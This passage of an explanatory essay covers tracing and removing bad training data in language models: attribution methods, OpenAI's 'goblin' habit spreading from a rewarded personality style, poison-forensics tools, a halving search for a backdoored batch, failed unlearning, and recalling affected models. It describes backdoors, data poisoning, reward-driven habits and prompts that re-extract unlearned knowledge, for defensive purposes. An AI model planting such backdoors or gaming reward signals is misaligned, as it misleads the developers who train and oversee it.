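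Sometimes no small set of examples is responsible for the bad behaviour. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference, and removing the most influential fifth only lowered the rate to 40%. Training on just 5% of the examples produced roughly the full effect. In a case like this, the developer should remove the whole dataset, which is easy if its records show which examples belong to the dataset.

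Broad habits are even harder to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to trace such habits in an OLMo model, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing the 10% of documents that each attribution method ranked highest didn't make the model say it any less. For most of the habits, no method did better than removing documents at random. The same methods did work on a dataset with planted bad advice. Most of the general habits also appeared in models trained on only a narrow part of the data, such as programming problems, so they probably didn't depend on a few documents.

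Different attribution methods can also point to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer in a dispute with a data supplier would have a reason to do this, so the contract between them should name the method in advance.

### OpenAI and the goblins

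OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a fault in its commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company's researchers found the first good clue in records of how people used the product. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

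The researchers then compared attempts at the same tasks during reinforcement learning that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the attempts that mentioned the creatures got higher scores on the measure meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The habit spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes how reusing a model's own answers as training data can reinforce such a habit.

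The useful records were those of the attempts, their scores and the grader that gave each score. A list of web pages would not have helped, because no outside document caused the behaviour. The search was unusually easy because "goblin" is a rare word that software can count. Even so, OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025 and didn't retire the Nerdy personality until March 2026. By the time it found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

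### Tracing deliberate poison

In the best-known work on tracing poison, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one known attack, such as a picture that a poisoned model misclassifies. Their method gradually clears the innocent data:

1. It estimates how each training example affects the model's weights and sorts the examples into two groups with similar effects.
2. It adjusts a copy of the model to cancel what it learned from one group.
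3. If the attack still works at least as well on that copy, it clears the group.
4. It splits the remaining examples again and continues until it can clear no more.

In tests on six kinds of attack, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified as poisoned really were, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Poison Forensics* (2021), lists running times from two minutes to about three and a half hours. An influence formula scored below 69% on a small image dataset and had not finished after 15 days on a larger one.

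These were image and malware classifiers, and in the backdoor tests 10% of the training data was poisoned, so the figures don't carry over to language models. In one test on 1.28 million pictures, the reported accuracy implies that the tool wrongly flagged about one in every 1,000 clean pictures. At that rate, a search for 250 bad documents among 15 billion would also flag about 15 million clean ones. Shan and colleagues say this kind of tool needs very few false positives, because its results could lead to accusations against people or companies.

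They also explain that once their method has identified the bad examples, the developer needs provenance records to find the supplier or the weak point where the examples got in. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace the malicious contributor directly when many parties train one model together. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), methods of this kind usually need a record of the weight changes each party sent in, which developers of code-completion models don't keep.

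### Ten training runs for 1,000 batches

A developer with good lineage records can also search for the cause by experiment. Suppose it fine-tuned a model on 1,000 batches of data, each from a recorded source, and one batch planted a backdoor whose trigger the developer now knows. It retrains the model without 500 of the batches. If the trigger no longer works, the bad batch is among the 500 it left out. If the trigger still works, the bad batch is among the 500 it kept. The developer then puts everything back, leaves out half of the remaining suspects and retrains again. The number of suspects falls like this:

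1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

That takes ten runs, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is just over 1,000. Testing the batches one at a time could take 999.

The developer could do all ten runs at once by numbering the batches in binary, with ten digits each. The first run leaves out every batch whose first digit is 1, the second leaves out every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the trigger stops working in a given run, the bad batch's number has a 1 in that place, and otherwise a 0. Together, the ten results give the full number.

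Both versions assume that exactly one batch is responsible. If two batches each contain enough poison to plant the backdoor alone, the trigger will still work whenever either one remains, and the search may end by identifying a clean batch. An eleventh run that leaves out only the identified batch would reveal the mistake. Poison spread over many batches can mislead the search in a similar way because, as Shan and colleagues note, poisoned examples usually work as a group.

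The test also has to be reliable. If each run has a 95% chance of giving the right answer, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The result is fairly clear for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but not for a behaviour that only becomes a little more common, which is why Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each of their filtering experiments. At 12 models per step, ten steps would take 120 runs.

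Fine-tuning uses so much less data than pretraining that a developer can often afford to repeat it. By contrast, repeating all of the training for OLMo 3's largest model ten times would cost about $27.5 million. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) say in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that one large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so ten runs for a leading commercial model could cost billions.

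A small stand-in model might make the search practical for some pretraining backdoors. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked in small models as well as larger ones, so a developer could try the halving search on small models and check the result on the large one. This would be less reliable for other behaviours, because Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ between models. It might fail completely for traits that pass only between closely related models, as in subliminal learning.

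### Removing the effect of bad data

A developer that finds the bad data still has to repair the model, either by retraining it without that data or by trying to remove the data's effect from the weights. A drug trial's analysis is easier to correct. If regulators stop trusting one hospital, a statistician can leave out its patients and rerun the analysis within hours, though the trial may then have too few patients to show whether the drug works.

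Retraining without the bad data is manageable for fine-tuning if the developer kept a checkpoint from before that data was added. For pretraining data, it usually means starting almost from the beginning, because developers shuffle their documents and the bad ones may appear throughout the run.

Unlearning, which takes less computation than retraining, adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. So far it is unreliable. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, which is more than most real investigators would have. None of the methods could undo every type of attack, and Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that they offer limited benefit over retraining.

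Unlearning can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Diamant and colleagues tried to make two language models forget dangerous biology. One method cut Llama 3's score on the dangerous questions from 69% to 26%, about what guessing would give, but prompts designed to extract the knowledge brought it back to 60%. Another method kept the score down to 28% against the same kind of prompts, but it also cut the model's score on safe questions about closely related biology from 100% to 26%. *Position* (2026) argues that poisoning is a particularly informative test of unlearning because it shows whether the data still affects the model's behaviour, not only whether the model avoids repeating it.

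Both remedies work less well when records are incomplete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them, the remaining 20% were enough to keep the harmful effects. One unlearning method did remove a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data, so partial knowledge can still help. But a developer that can look up everything from a bad source has a much better chance of removing the harmful effects than one that removes only the examples it happened to notice.

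### Recalling other models

Lineage is most useful for finding other models with the same problem. A developer can search its manifests for every model trained on a bad batch, much as a carmaker looks up which cars contain a faulty brake. This doesn't require an attribution method, since the developer only has to know which models received the data.

The list should cover models that trained on the batch directly and models that learned from an affected model's output, including any still in training. Once a developer knows the cause of a problem, it can use lineage to check its current runs the same day and decide whether to stop any of them before spending more. Lineage couldn't have prevented the goblin problem in GPT-5.5, because OpenAI started training that model before it knew the cause.

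Being on the list doesn't prove that a model is faulty. Two models can learn different things from the same data, and later training may have weakened the effect, so the developer still has to test each one. If the developer knows a backdoor's trigger, it can block prompts that contain the trigger while it prepares a better repair. OpenAI used a similar stopgap for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, adding an instruction to discourage talk of goblins.

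A recall across several companies would be much less complete. Most models on Hugging Face lack metadata that identifies their training data. Developers could search for a bad document by its hash, but the search would miss reworded copies, such as the mathematics prompts that Llama reworded and that ended up in OLMo 3. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve weights that other people have downloaded. For those, it can only publish a list of the affected versions and the hashes of the bad data, and hope that people who built on those versions check.
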